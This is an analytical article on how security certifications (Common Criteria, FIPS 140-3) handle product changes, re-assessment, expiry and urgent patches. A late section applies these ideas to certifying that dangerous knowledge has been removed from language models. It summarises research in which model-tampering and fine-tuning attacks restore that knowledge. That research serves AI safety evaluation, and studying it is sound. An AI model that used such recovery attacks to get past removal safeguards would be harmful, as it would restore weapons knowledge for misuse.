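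The developer made three changes besides bug fixes. It updated Apache Tomcat, the web server inside the product, from version 9.0.91 to 9.0.104. It named Oracle and Temurin Java 17, 21 and 25 as the only Java versions it had explicitly tested, and added warnings for administrators who install the product with any other version. It also let administrators enter a new licence number through a web page instead of editing a file and restarting the service.

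There were six bug fixes. Some were plainly unrelated to security, such as download links that failed when a customer used a non-standard network port. Two others were closer to the product's purpose:

- When an administrator supplied additional names for a digital certificate on an upload page and the certificate request contained names too, the product included only the names from the request. It now includes both sets.
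- Somebody could send specially made invalid requests to the public search page, and each one tied up a database connection. Enough of them would use up all the connections and make the product shut down. The new version checks requests earlier and releases the connections.

The developer rated the changes as minor, individually and in total, on the grounds that none altered a security requirement, a security function or the interfaces to those functions. For Tomcat, it had read the list of changes and the corresponding source code, and found only internal restructuring, faster processing and bug fixes in the parts that matter to CertAgent. Java is outside the target of evaluation, so the new warnings did not affect the target.

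The developer also ran the regression tests on the same two operating systems as before, Windows Server 2019 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.2. The tests covered all the updates and fixes and, according to the developer, most of the security requirements that the changes did not touch. An evaluator searched public vulnerability databases, covering the nine months since the previous round, and found no applicable weakness that the update had left open. The US validation team then reviewed the changes and agreed that they were minor. None of the changes required further testing by evaluators.

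The reasoning is clear, but it depends heavily on what counts as security. Shutting down a certificate authority by sending it invalid requests is an attack in the ordinary sense of the word. The developer called the fault "an internal resource management defect", and the repair did not change the certified requirements. Under the EU regulation, a change to the target that resolves an exploitable vulnerability is major, so a European certification body might have had to send the same repair to a laboratory. The repair to the additional names also changes the contents of certificates, and issuing those is the product's main job. The developer answered that the rules for validating and issuing certificates had stayed the same.

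In the previous round, described in CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report*, the developer added an option to accept certificate requests signed with unapproved algorithms, for customers whose older software could not yet use the approved ones. It rated the option as minor because the product behaves exactly as before in the evaluated mode. This is correct under the rules, since the Common Criteria certificate covers only that mode. However, a customer may run a version on the certified list in a mode the certificate does not cover.

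The December report also describes the changes mainly relative to the previous maintained version. The developer tested that the product still behaved like the originally evaluated version, and the confidential analysis may include a full comparison with it. But a customer cannot tell from the public report alone how much the product has changed since the laboratory evaluated it.

### Can the developer be trusted to decide?

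The recognition arrangement explicitly relies on authorities having "an appropriate level of trust" in the developer and the evidence it supplies. This trust has a drawback, because the developer benefits when a change is classified as minor. The certificate then soon covers the new version, and no laboratory has to evaluate the product. If the change is major, the developer has to pay for an evaluation and wait for the result, and in the meantime customers that require certified products may not be able to buy the new version.

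A developer can honestly misjudge how a change affects security. The people who wrote the change presumably believed it was safe. If the same company then analyses its effect on security, it may repeat the assumptions that led to a mistake. An independent evaluator is useful partly because it does not share those assumptions.

A larger update shows how heavily a scheme can rely on the developer's account. CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Cisco Catalyst 8500 Series Edge Routers* (2025) covers a move from version 17.15 of the router software to version 17.18. The update contained 14 new features, more than 50 bug fixes and patches for 23 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Cisco and CCEVS classed all of these changes as minor. The report is dated 12 December, two days after Cisco submitted its analysis.

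Cisco sorted the changes into those outside the evaluated configuration and those inside it that left the security requirements intact. Many, such as fixes for internet telephony, were clearly in the first group. But one fixed a memory leak in the setup of encrypted connections, which Cisco acknowledged was within the evaluation's scope. Cisco argued that this fix changed only how the software handles memory, not how it carries out the encryption protocols. That may well be true, but memory handling is a common source of security flaws, and the public report contains only Cisco's conclusion.

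Cisco did not repeat the tests from the original evaluation. It reasoned that they would still succeed, because its regression tests had shown that the existing features worked as before, and the evaluated security functions rely on those features. The regression results are reasonable evidence that the update did not break anything obvious. They are weaker evidence that it did not introduce a new vulnerability, because software can pass every test of its normal functions and still respond badly to an input that only an attacker would send.

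The published table also has a small mistake. It lists a new tool for collecting data on how customers use their routers twice, and the second entry gives a reason that belongs to a different feature, one for converting between internet protocols. The mistake is harmless, and the first entry gives a proper reason, which is that the tool is not part of the evaluated configuration. But neither the developer nor the authority corrected the mistake before publication, which suggests that nobody checked every line closely. The tool is also switched on by default, so a customer who wants the certified configuration can't assume that the factory settings provide it.

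These two reports show how the authority reached its decisions, but not whether the decisions were right. Products with maintained certificates may be just as secure as newly evaluated ones. To find out, an authority could have a laboratory fully evaluate a random sample of the changes it had accepted as minor and count how many the laboratory would have called major. Without such checks, people would discover a wrong classification only when the change caused a visible problem.

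The developer does face some pressure to be careful. IPA requires it to be able to produce its analysis if something later goes wrong with the changed product, and an authority that has been misled once can demand more evidence the next time. Customers and competitors can also check the maintenance report, at least where it includes reasons. These pressures work best against careless or dishonest claims, because a developer that has made an honest mistake does not know its claim is wrong.

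Sending every change to a laboratory would make the check more independent, but it would not remove the conflict of interest. The developer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has a commercial reason not to seem too strict, although the authority supervises its work. It would also cause delays. The laboratory's evaluation of the Cisco routers ended in August 2025, and the software had changed by December. If each release needed a full re-evaluation, most versions in use would have no certificate, and customers that needed one would have to stay on a version without the 23 security patches.

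This is a strong argument against full re-evaluation of every change, but it does not show that the developer's own tests are enough. An authority could send a random selection of minor changes to a laboratory, or extend the subset evaluation so that a laboratory spends a few days on the riskiest part of an update. For the Cisco routers, the laboratory might have tested the encrypted connections and skipped the telephony fixes. FIPS 140 already gives laboratories a larger role when a certified product changes.

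## How does FIPS 140 sort changes to a cryptographic module?

A FIPS 140 certificate covers a specific version of a module in the operational environment where a laboratory tested it. If the vendor changes the code, even slightly, the new version is unvalidated until the CMVP adds it to a certificate.

The CMVP sorts changes into a fixed list of categories, whereas Common Criteria authorities decide case by case whether a change is minor or major. The vendor and its laboratory have to find the category that fits. It determines whether the code may change, which tests the laboratory repeats and whether the certificate's expiry date moves. If a changed module fits none of the revalidation categories, it counts as a new module and needs a full validation.

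NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security set out twelve categories, including full validation, in section 7.1 of version 2.4 of their management manual (May 2025). They have since archived that version, so vendors should check the details in the current one. The structure seems to have survived, because the 2026 entries in NIST's log of guidance changes, *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, still refer to two of the categories and to the manual's rules on moving modules to new environments.

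### A laboratory handles every change

An accredited laboratory has to process every change and submit it to the CMVP, even a new telephone number for the vendor's contact person. The vendor first reviews all the FIPS 140-3 requirements and documents how the change affects them. The laboratory then makes its own assessment, runs any necessary tests and submits a summary of the changes with the updated test records. Common Criteria does not require a laboratory to process minor changes to a product.

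The laboratory also needs a reliable copy of the old version for comparison. If the vendor has switched laboratories since the original validation, it must give the new laboratory the design documents and source code of both versions and, for most kinds of code change, the old test report. The new laboratory has to confirm that the old version it received is identical to the validated one. It then examines each change and checks that the vendor made no others, including by accident, as could happen if a build tool picks up a newer version of a library.

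For some categories, the laboratory must also run a set list of regression tests. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* includes a table of the minimum tests for each category. The rules for ten of the twelve categories are:

| Category | What has changed | May the code change? | Tests the laboratory repeats | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor update (VUP) | Contact details, or grammar in the module's public documentation | No | None | Same |
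| Vendor-affirmed environment (VAOE) | The list of environments that only the vendor vouches for | No | None | Same |
| Non-security-relevant (NSRL) | Code or hardware that affects no security requirement | Yes, within that limit | Those for any affected assertions | Same |
| Operational environment update (OEUP) | The tested operating systems or hardware | Only as far as the new environment requires | Algorithm tests and the full regression list | Same |
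| Algorithm update (ALG) | A test now exists for an algorithm already in the module | No | The algorithm test and any affected assertions | Same |
| Rebrand (RBND) | The vendor's name and branding | Only names, logos and colours | Normally none | Inherited from the original certificate |
| Port sub-chip (PTSC) | The chip around an unchanged cryptographic subsystem | Only as far as the new chip requires | The full regression list, and sometimes algorithm tests | Inherited from the original certificate |
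| Physical enclosure (PHYS) | The casing | No | Physical security tests | Same |
| Update (UPDT) | Security-relevant items, within the 30% limit | Yes | Affected assertions, algorithm tests and the full regression list | New date, normally five years ahead |
| Full submission (FS) | Anything else | Yes | All tests | New date, normally five years ahead |

The other two categories cover repairs to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVE) and the replacement of algorithms that NIST is phasing out (TRNS).

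### Code with no security relevance

Many routine software updates probably belong in the NSRL category, which covers changes to code or hardware that don't affect security. The new version goes on the existing certificate, and the laboratory can usually test much less than it would after a security-relevant change.

FIPS 140-3 has no general definition of security, so NIST uses the standard's list of security objectives and requirements. A change is security-relevant if it affects how the module meets one of them. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "security-relevant", so a vendor may repair a publicly catalogued vulnerability under NSRL if the repair affects none of the requirements. The CMVP is more lenient here than the EU is with Common Criteria certificates.

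The laboratory must check the vendor's claim that a change has no security relevance. It decides which documents it needs, such as the source code or a comparison of the old and new versions, and independently verifies that they are accurate. It then reviews every assertion that applies to the module to identify any that the change affects and any that the laboratory did not test before but now should. It runs the tests for those assertions, plus any others needed to confirm that the change does not affect security.

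A change that is supposed to have no effect on security can still affect some assertions, because some concern simple facts about the module, such as its version number. The changed code has a new version number, so NIST expects the laboratory to repeat at least the test that covers it.

The laboratory runs these tests on every new version, in at least one configuration and, for software, in at least one of the listed environments. This minimum is enough only if the source code compiles to the same binary, the file the machine runs, across all configurations and environments. Suppose a vendor fixes a bug in firmware shared by two hardware models. If the fixed code compiles to the same binary for both models, the laboratory can test either one. If the binaries differ, it has to test both. Any version, configuration or environment left untested comes off the certificate unless the laboratory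 can justify the omission.

The laboratory doesn't have to repeat the algorithm tests for an NSRL change. It also generally checks the module against the guidance that applied at the original validation, so a recent NSRL update doesn't show that the module meets current requirements.

This is still a stronger check than the one on Cisco's routers under Common Criteria. But the vendor usually pays the FIPS laboratory too, and much of the testing consists of reading documents. According to NIST, almost 200 test steps require the tester to verify that the vendor's documentation includes certain information and is accurate, and about 50 more require the tester to verify a statement from the documentation. Laboratories used to answer these steps inconsistently. Since September 2024, they have had to cite the exact document and passage, and they may not paste the same confirmation into every answer.

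A laboratory that is unsure whether a change qualifies as NSRL can ask the CMVP before submitting. It must describe each change and explain why the change is not security-relevant.

### New environments and newly testable algorithms

Under OEUP, a vendor can add a tested operating system or hardware platform to the certificate without changing the module. The laboratory repeats the algorithm tests in the new environment and runs the full regression list. If the module needs a validated source of randomness, the vendor must first have that source validated on the new platform. Once the CMVP accepts the results, it gives the same assurance for the new environment as for the original ones.

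The vendor may change code only as needed for the module to run correctly in the new environment. NIST gives the example of compiler settings. The 2004 Common Criteria document treated such a change as probably major, but the CMVP allows it and requires a full set of regression tests.

A vendor may not add an unrelated bug fix, even a harmless one, to an OEUP submission. It must either submit the fix separately under NSRL or put both changes into an UPDT submission, which can be combined with other categories. NIST keeps most categories separate so that it can process submissions efficiently. The separation probably also makes test results easier to interpret, because an unrelated fix cannot have caused a failure in the new environment.

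ALG covers cases where the module stays the same but better evidence about it becomes available. NIST sometimes approves an algorithm before a test for it is available, and its guidance may then let vendors use the algorithm and affirm that they have implemented it correctly. After NIST releases a test, vendors have between three and six months before new submissions must include it. If the test comes out between July and September, for example, the CMVP stops accepting affirmations for that algorithm in new submissions after 31 December.

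A vendor with an older certificate can then have the algorithm tested and use ALG to list it as tested. ALG does not allow changes to the module's code or configuration. Many approved algorithms require a self-test, in which the module checks its own calculations, for instance by encrypting a known message and comparing the result with the right answer. If the module lacks the self-test for the newly testable algorithm, the vendor has to add it under another category.

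### New brands, chips and casings

Companies often sell another manufacturer's module under their own name. For a rebrand, the laboratory has to confirm that the two modules are identical and submit the original manufacturer's written permission, which states who controls the code and who is responsible for later updates. The code may change only to show the new name, logo or colours. The new vendor gets its own certificate, but it keeps the original expiry date.

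PTSC applies when a chip maker moves a validated cryptographic subsystem into a different chip. The laboratory first checks that the subsystem's design has no security-relevant changes. It then runs the full regression list on the finished chip. Simulating the design isn't enough because, as NIST points out, signal delays, noise and errors in turning the design into circuits can make a real chip behave differently. European smart card certifiers require new tests after re-synthesis for much the same reason.

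NIST treats a new casing as a security-relevant change, even though the module works as before, because the casing may protect the module from tampering. The laboratory has to show that the new casing gives the same protection, and at physical security levels 2 to 4 it must submit an updated report on the physical tests.

A vendor can also list several hardware models on one certificate if they have the same cryptography, services, self-tests and security levels. The laboratory fully tests at least one model and tests the others according to how they differ. The rules in NIST's tables are very specific:

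- If two models differ only in the capacity of their hard disks or the number of fans, the parts list is enough.
- If one has NAND flash memory and the other NOR flash, the laboratory repeats a short list of tests. It must at least check that each model properly erases its keys.
- If only one has a FireWire port, the laboratory also repeats a short list, because an attacker could use the port to copy keys from memory.
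- If one has a hard disk and the other a solid-state drive, the laboratory runs the full regression list, because the two kinds of drive store firmware and secret values differently.

These rules do not cover randomness, which the vendor and laboratory have to analyse for every model that differs. Some modules generate random numbers from the tiny movements of a hard disk's read head. A disk with more platters, or one filled with helium instead of air, has different turbulence inside, which changes the pattern of those movements. A larger disk normally makes no difference to security, but in these modules it could make the keys easier to guess.

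### The 30% rule

UPDT is the category for security-relevant changes that are too limited to justify a full validation. To decide whether a module qualifies, the laboratory counts changes to five kinds of item:

- approved or allowed algorithms
- sensitive security parameters, such as keys and passwords
- approved security services, which are operations that the module offers, such as generating a key
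- self-tests
- security states, as set out in the module's finite state model. This describes the module as a set of conditions, such as "waiting for login" or "error", and the ways it can pass from one to another.

For each kind, the laboratory reports to the CMVP the share of items affected by the changes. None of the five shares may exceed the limit. In NIST's example, changes to 2 of 10 services come to 20%, which qualifies. Changes to 4 of 10 would come to 40%, and the module would need a full submission.

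Because the laboratory calculates the shares separately, a broad update can qualify when a narrow one doesn't. An invented module with 55 items in total shows the difference:

| Kind of item | Total | Changed in update A | Changed in update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 12 | 3 (25%) | 0 |
| Security parameters | 20 | 5 (25%) | 0 |
| Services | 10 | 2 (20%) | 4 (40%) |
| Self-tests | 8 | 2 (25%) | 0 |
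| Security states | 5 | 1 (20%) | 0 |
| All items | 55 | 13 (24%) | 4 (7%) |

Update A qualifies for UPDT although it changes almost a quarter of the module's security items. Update B changes only 7% of them but needs a full submission because all four changes are to services. In a very small module, even one change can be too many for UPDT. For example, if a module has only three self-tests, changing one of them changes 33%.

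The manual requires "less than" 30% in one sentence but only forbids exceeding 30% in another, so it is unclear whether 3 changed services out of 10 would qualify. The manual's summary table also uses "less than", which is probably the safer reading. Section 7.1 also does not explain how to count additions, so a vendor that adds 3 services to an existing 10 could report 30% of the old total or 23% of the new one.

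The larger weakness is that the laboratory counts items without considering how important each one is. A new version of the random number generator counts as one changed algorithm, even if the module uses it to create every key, and so does a small correction to an algorithm that customers hardly use. The laboratory also doesn't consider how many lines were rewritten or how likely two changes are to interact badly.

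Both the count and the tests may miss some effects of a change. FIPS 140-3 has a section on non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key from a chip's power use, but the CMVP has not yet set any requirements for it. If a vendor rewrites an encryption routine in a way that leaks more of the key, the laboratory would count one changed algorithm and confirm that it still gives the right answers. It would not have to measure the leak unless the vendor claims that the module resists such attacks. For a smart card under Common Criteria, measuring such leaks would be one of the laboratory's main tasks.

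These gaps matter less because the laboratory tests the module whether or not the changes exceed the 30% limit. The limit mainly determines whether the laboratory also has to repeat tests that the changes probably don't affect. In an UPDT submission, the laboratory tests every affected assertion, however few items have changed, and runs the full regression list. The module has to meet all current guidance, as it would in a full submission. The laboratory must explain why the changes fall below the limit, and the CMVP can disagree and require a full submission.

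The CMVP compares each update with the previously validated version, and section 7.1 has no rule for adding up the shares changed in successive updates. A vendor could apparently change 40% of a module's services in two updates of 20% each. After several such updates, the module might have little in common with the one that was fully tested. Common Criteria guards against this by keeping the original evaluation as the baseline, but a FIPS laboratory at least tests the module at every UPDT.

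Waiting times restrict this strategy, because the CMVP accepts a revalidation only after it has completed the previous validation. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 of a cryptographic module for Go entered review in December 2025, and that the laboratory was still waiting for comments when the developers already had an algorithm certificate for version 1.26.0. Some vendors instead save up their changes for 6 or 12 months, one of several strategies that Fabis suggests to a testing laboratory's customers in *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*. Saving up changes reduces the number of submissions, but a large batch is more likely to exceed the limit.

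If the vendor lowers a module's security level in one area of the standard, it can use UPDT, and the laboratory fully tests that area. If the vendor raises the level in any area, the module counts as new and needs a full submission.

### Environments that nobody has tested

Vendors can also vouch for a module in an environment where no laboratory has tested it. The CMVP calls this vendor affirmation. NIST lets the vendor recompile a software module for a new environment if the source code stays the same. At level 1, the new environment can be any general-purpose computer that runs the operating system listed on the certificate or a compatible one, such as another in the same family. Firmware must keep the same version of its operating system. Modules with physical security at level 2 or above don't qualify, because a laboratory would have to repeat the physical tests.

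The vendor names the new environment in the module's security policy, the public document that describes the module and how to operate it. A laboratory submits the revised policy under VAOE without running any tests. The CMVP makes no statement about whether the module works correctly in that environment or about the strength of the keys it generates there, and the security policy has to warn readers of this. The warning about keys matters because many modules get their randomness from the computer they run on, and a different computer may supply less.

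Recompiling a module for another system may well produce a new binary, but under vendor affirmation nobody outside the company has to test it. This seems at odds with the rule for NSRL changes, which requires the laboratory to test each distinct binary. The difference is that the certificate does not list affirmed environments. Fabis explains that affirmation carries less weight than laboratory testing, and that customers have to decide for themselves whether to accept it. A buyer who checks only that a product has a certificate number could easily miss this distinction.

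Users can move a level 1 module to a compatible environment in the same way, again without any statement from the CMVP. But any modification they make voids the validation, so an agency that patches an open-source module itself is running unvalidated cryptography, even if the patch is good. The one exception is that users may recompile unmodified source code if they exactly follow a method described in the security policy. If a vendor needs to change the source code to support a new environment, it cannot use affirmation, and a laboratory has to review and test the result.

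### How the older scenarios compare

FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, had fewer and broader categories. A 2017 conference presentation by Corsec (2017), a certification consultancy, lists five scenarios, which correspond roughly to the current ones:

| FIPS 140-2 scenario | What it covered | Closest FIPS 140-3 category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrative updates, code with no security relevance, new environments, newly testable algorithms, rebranding | VUP, NSRL, OEUP, ALG, RBND |
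| 2 | A later expiry date for the certificate | UPDT for an unchanged module |
| 3 | Changes to less than 30% of security-relevant features | UPDT |
| 4 | Changes to the casing only | PHYS |
| 5 | Everything else | FS |

Scenario 3A covered vulnerability repairs, and NIST widened Scenario 3B to cover algorithm transitions in general, as atsec's *FIPS newsletter* (2023) reports.

FIPS 140-2 already had a 30% limit, but applied it to the module's security-relevant features as a whole. The module also had to be similar to the original, with only minor changes to its security policy and finite state model, according to wording reproduced on the blog of SafeLogic, a supplier of cryptographic modules. Under that pooled count, Update B in the invented example would have been well below 30%. Counting five shares separately leaves less to the laboratory's judgement and gives the CMVP figures it can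 check, but it also produces odd results like the one for Update B.

The rule for newly testable algorithms is narrower than it was under FIPS 140-2, when a vendor could also add functions that the laboratory had not tested during the original validation. ALG now covers only algorithms that the module could already use in its approved mode, and the vendor needs a different category for anything else.

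Splitting up Scenario 1 has made the required tests more predictable, since a new operating system and a corrected logo no longer share a category, but it has also made the right category harder to find. The testing laboratory atsec acknowledges in *FIPS 140-3 submission scenarios*, written while the management manual was still a draft, that the choice can be daunting, and offers vendors a flow chart.

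## What if the product stays the same but attacks improve?

A certified product can become easier to attack even if nobody changes it. Researchers publish new techniques, and the equipment for old ones gets cheaper. An impact analysis report will not show this, because it starts from a list of the developer's changes.

This gap in Common Criteria is deliberate. Maintenance only compares a new version with the original evaluation, and Common Criteria states that maintenance gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since the original certificate. If a laboratory evaluated a product in early 2023 and the authority accepted a minor update in late 2026, the product would have a recent maintenance report, but the grounds for confidence in it would still date from early 2023. A buyer could easily misread the newer date. Some authorities ask for a little more. In the US scheme, for example,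 an evaluator searched vulnerability databases for CertAgent, but such a search finds only weaknesses that have already been catalogued.

### Testing an unchanged product again

In this case, the certificate holder can apply to the authority for a re-assessment. It does not need an impact analysis report, since it has no changes to analyse. The laboratory that did the original evaluation then reopens the vulnerability analysis and keeps the rest of its earlier results. The holder should also show that its development procedures are still in order, or the laboratory may have to check those too.

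The evaluation lab first re-rates how hard it is to exploit each weakness it listed in the original evaluation, including some that were real but out of reach of the attacker the certificate assumes. It then searches public sources and the evaluation evidence for new weaknesses, and runs penetration tests where needed.

A chip certified at EAL5 has to resist an attacker of "moderate" potential. Its evaluators might know that a laser could extract its key, but only with rare equipment and months of expert work. If the equipment is cheap four years later and someone has published instructions, the attack may be within a moderate attacker's reach. In that case the chip would fail, even though it is physically unchanged.

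The original security target still applies, so the laboratory considers new attack techniques but not new circumstances. If the developer assumed in 2022 that the product would sit in a locked room, the laboratory assumes the same, even if most customers now keep it in a shop. Re-assessment is also voluntary under the 2021 document, and a holder can request it once or at regular intervals.

### What a holder can keep private

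A positive result means that the product still reaches the level of vulnerability analysis stated in its security target. The consequences depend on whether the holder lets the authority publish the re-assessment report:

| Result | Report published | Report not published |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The authority extends the certificate's validity | No change |
| Negative | The certificate stays valid until its existing expiry date, but the level that the product reached becomes public | The certificate is no longer valid and moves to the archive |

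A product can therefore fail and keep its certificate, as long as the public can find out how far its resistance to attack has fallen. This is defensible if a certificate only records what was true on the day of issue, because buyers can read the new level and decide for themselves. But a buyer who checks only that the product is on the certified list may never see the new level.

A holder that fails can keep the details private by giving up the certificate. The certificate then goes to the same archive as expired ones, so someone looking up the product can see that it is no longer valid but may not be able to tell why. An expiry date still in the future would be a clue.

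A holder has little to gain from a private application, since a pass changes nothing and it loses the certificate if the product fails. It also can't apply privately and ask for publication once it knows the result. According to IPA, the applicant must decide on publication when it applies and cannot later switch from "no publication" to "publication". A holder could presumably still pay a laboratory for informal tests first and apply only if they went well. Japan sets no limit on the number of re-assessments, so a product that keeps passing can stay certified indefinitely.

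The EU's rules for the EUCC, as amended in December 2025, are stricter, because a holder cannot keep a certificate after a failed re-assessment simply by publishing the result. If the re-assessment succeeds, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the European Commission states that the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue another with a different scope, for example one that leaves out the function that no longer resists attack.

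This protects buyers who check only the certificate. It also gives a holder that suspects a problem a good reason not to apply, so it matters who can start the process. For protection profiles, the amended rules let the certification body begin a review "for other justified reasons" without waiting for the holder.

### Five years, for administrative reasons

Common Criteria certificates had no expiry date until June 2019, when the countries that recognise one another's certificates began limiting their validity. The default is now five years. CCDB, the board that maintains the policy, states that certificates "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance" and rejects reading the five years as an estimate of how long a product stays secure. Nobody can predict how attacks will develop, so an evaluation cannot establish how long its results will remain technically valid.

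The certificate's five-year period is an "administrative validity", which governs tasks such as listing the product and archiving the evidence. The CCDB chose five years to balance the needs of certification bodies and businesses, and can set a different period for particular protection profiles. Users have to judge whether a certified product is still safe enough for them.

The distinction is less clear in practice. To keep a product on the list for another five years, the holder must have it pass a re-assessment, which is a technical test. But the expiry date doesn't force this test when an attack improves, so a technique published a month after certification could go unexamined for almost five years.

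### Expiry and algorithm transitions under FIPS 140

FIPS 140 has no separate re-assessment procedure. The nearest equivalent is a UPDT submission for an unchanged module, in which the laboratory tests the module against current guidance and the certificate gets a new expiry date. If the vendor does nothing, the certificate moves to the historical list after five years. Geomys' Go module, for example, received its certificate on 13 November 2026, and NIST lists its expiry date as 12 November 2031.

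NIST's *2016-2014 Notices* announced the rule in November 2015, to take effect in February 2017. NIST then planned to move every module last validated before February 2012 to the historical list, along with everything validated under FIPS 140-1, the first version of the standard.

NIST's *Validated Modules* distinguishes historical modules from revoked ones. Federal agencies should not put a historical module into a new system, but they can still buy it for an existing one and may decide to keep using it after assessing the risk. A vendor may not use a revoked certificate to show compliance. A module that relies on functions from a second validated module also becomes historical when the second one expires, even if its own certificate has years left.

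Modules can also move early because NIST stops accepting an algorithm. NIST sets a last date for submitting new modules that use the algorithm in their approved mode, and sometimes a date on which existing certificates become historical. The gap between the two varies a good deal, as these examples from NIST show:

| Algorithm | Last date for new submissions | When existing certificates became historical |
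|---|---|---|
| RSA key generation and signatures under the old FIPS 186-2 standard | 31 August 2020 | 1 September 2020 |
| Key agreement under older versions of NIST's SP 800-56A | 31 December 2020 | 1 July 2022 |
| Triple-DES encryption | 31 December 2023 | 1 January 2024 for FIPS 140-3 modules, no move for FIPS 140-2 modules |
| DSA key generation and signatures | 4 February 2024 | No move |

TRNS is the revalidation category for vendors that need to replace such an algorithm. According to NIST, its predecessor under FIPS 140-2, Scenario 3B, did not change the expiry date. In a 2018 transition, NIST refused this kind of revalidation for modules already on the historical list, so a vendor that waited too long needed another route.

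Because a weak algorithm is weak in every module that uses it, NIST can use an algorithm transition to act on all of them at once, without laboratory work. It can also act before an attack is practical. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST plans to move from algorithms that a quantum computer could break to ones that should resist it. But a transition doesn't help when a vendor has implemented a sound algorithm badly. A re-assessment under Common Criteria could catch that, because the laboratory attacks the actual product.

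### The September 2026 deadline

The largest recent move to the historical list came from a planned deadline, not from new attacks. NIST had announced well in advance that FIPS 140-2 modules could go into new systems until 21 September 2026, and that their certificates would then become historical regardless of their own expiry dates. In its policy memorandum *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026), the US Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, called the change a challenge for its testing.

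NIST's active list in early December 2026 shows the effect. It has 771 certificates, well below the "over 1,000" still given in NIST's general description of the programme. Under the five-year rule alone, the list would include modules validated as far back as December 2021, but it has nothing older than December 2022. NIST issued certificates 4403 to 4674 in 2023 and the first weeks of 2024, and only six of those 272 are still active. Nearly all the rest were probably FIPS 140-2 certificates.

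None of these modules became weaker on 22 September. Some may be sound and others may have had known problems for years, but they are all on the same list. A module can be labelled historical because of its age, a replaced standard or a rejected algorithm, so an agency has to find out which reason applies before it can judge the risk.

### EUCLEAK: a flaw that evaluators missed for 14 years

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed a flaw called EUCLEAK in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon. Many security products used the library, including YubiKeys, small devices that people plug into a computer to log in to their accounts. One step in the library's signature calculation took slightly longer or shorter depending on a secret number. An attacker who had the device and measured its electromagnetic emissions could work out the private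 key and copy the device.

According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Evaluators probably took a fresh look fewer times than that. The products shared a library, and laboratories reuse earlier results that still apply, so some evaluators may have relied on a colleague's conclusions. Re-assessment has the same weakness, because the original laboratory normally does it and reuses its own results.

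Cryptographers had known since the 1990s that timing differences can reveal keys, so the first evaluators could in principle have found the EUCLEAK flaw, and the case was not purely one of attacks improving. Whether attacks improved or evaluators missed a flaw matters little to a buyer, because either way the product is unchanged and the old grounds for confidence are gone.

The discovery did not by itself cancel any certificates. When Roche published, Infineon had already fixed the library, but as far as Roche knew, the new version had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. For a time, the certified version was the vulnerable one. Under the 2021 rules, such a certificate can remain valid until the authority withdraws it, the holder fails a re-assessment that it keeps private, or its five-year term ends. Owners of older YubiKeys could not install a fix because the firmware cannot be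 updated.

FIPS 140 certificates gave no protection either. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists EUCLEAK among the flaws in validated modules, along with ROCA, a 2017 flaw in how Infineon's library generated RSA keys. A module can have the EUCLEAK flaw and still meet the standard because the CMVP has no requirements for non-invasive attacks.

### A model that passes today's recovery tests

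A removal certificate that included a recovery claim would have the same problem. If later tests are better, a model that passed can fail them even though its weights haven't changed.

Results on language models suggest that attacks on an unchanged model are likely to improve. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tried 11 attacks on leading methods for removing harmful knowledge. Five changed only the model's input, and six altered its internal state or weights. Even the best removal methods failed within 16 steps of further training, a tiny amount. A laboratory that tested only by asking questions might have passed some of these models.

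Developers can make recovery much harder by filtering the training data from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons, and the resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. This result is far stronger, but it covers only the attacks the paper tested. A certificate based on it should state those attacks and that amount of training, and should not promise that the knowledge can never return.

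A model that failed an earlier test can also pass a better one, as happened with the new comparison group in Gulati and Wunder's experiment. The certificate would therefore need to name both the model and the version of the tests.

For AI models, an issuer could borrow from both schemes. Re-assessment would be simpler for a model than for a chip, because the laboratory can run new tests on a stored copy with the same hash. The issuer should probably decide when to re-assess, since a developer whose model might fail has little reason to ask. Five years between tests would be too long, because the methods of removal and recovery are both new.

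An issuer could also copy NIST's algorithm transitions. If researchers showed that a new attack defeats a removal method on many different models, the issuer could set a date on which all certificates that depend on that method become historical. Developers would have until then to remove the knowledge in another way. This would be quicker than testing every model, but unfair to a developer whose model resists the attack, so the issuer might let that developer apply for an individual re-assessment.

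How much to publish is harder to settle, because customers need to know that a model has failed, but a detailed report could help somebody restore dangerous knowledge. The Common Criteria practice of publishing the level the product reached would be a reasonable compromise, because an issuer could state how much effort recovering the knowledge took without describing the technique. For weapons knowledge, the EU's rule of withdrawing the certificate seems safer than leaving it valid at a lower level. Neither would help much once the developer has released the weights, because people who have downloaded the model can keep using it, just as the older YubiKeys stayed in use.

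## What happens when an update cannot wait for certification?

Suppose someone publishes a flaw in a validated cryptographic module and the vendor releases a repair within days. The repaired version is safer, but no laboratory has tested it. A US federal agency that installs it is using unvalidated cryptography, which officially counts as no protection. If the agency waits for validation, it complies with the rules but keeps using a module with a flaw that attackers know about.

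Government advice is to patch promptly, but the validation process doesn't let vendors release patches quickly while keeping their modules validated. NIST calls this a dilemma for federal users on the page for its automation project. Even a patch that doesn't change the module can cause the problem, because it may change the environment the module runs in.

### Patch first, then revalidate

The CMVP strongly recommends patching a module even though the patched version is unvalidated until the CMVP accepts it, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated August 2026). The CMVP also urges vendors to have a laboratory test the patched module quickly and to submit it through an expedited process.

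The CMVP says it has neither the information nor the authority to make the final decision, so it leaves that to the organisation that uses the module. This is reasonable, because the risk depends on how and where the organisation uses it. A flaw may matter little to an agency that never uses the affected function, or that keeps the device in a guarded room if the attack requires physical access. A hasty patch can also introduce a new fault. But when attackers can reach a serious flaw over a network, the known danger usually outweighs the risk of installing an untested patch.

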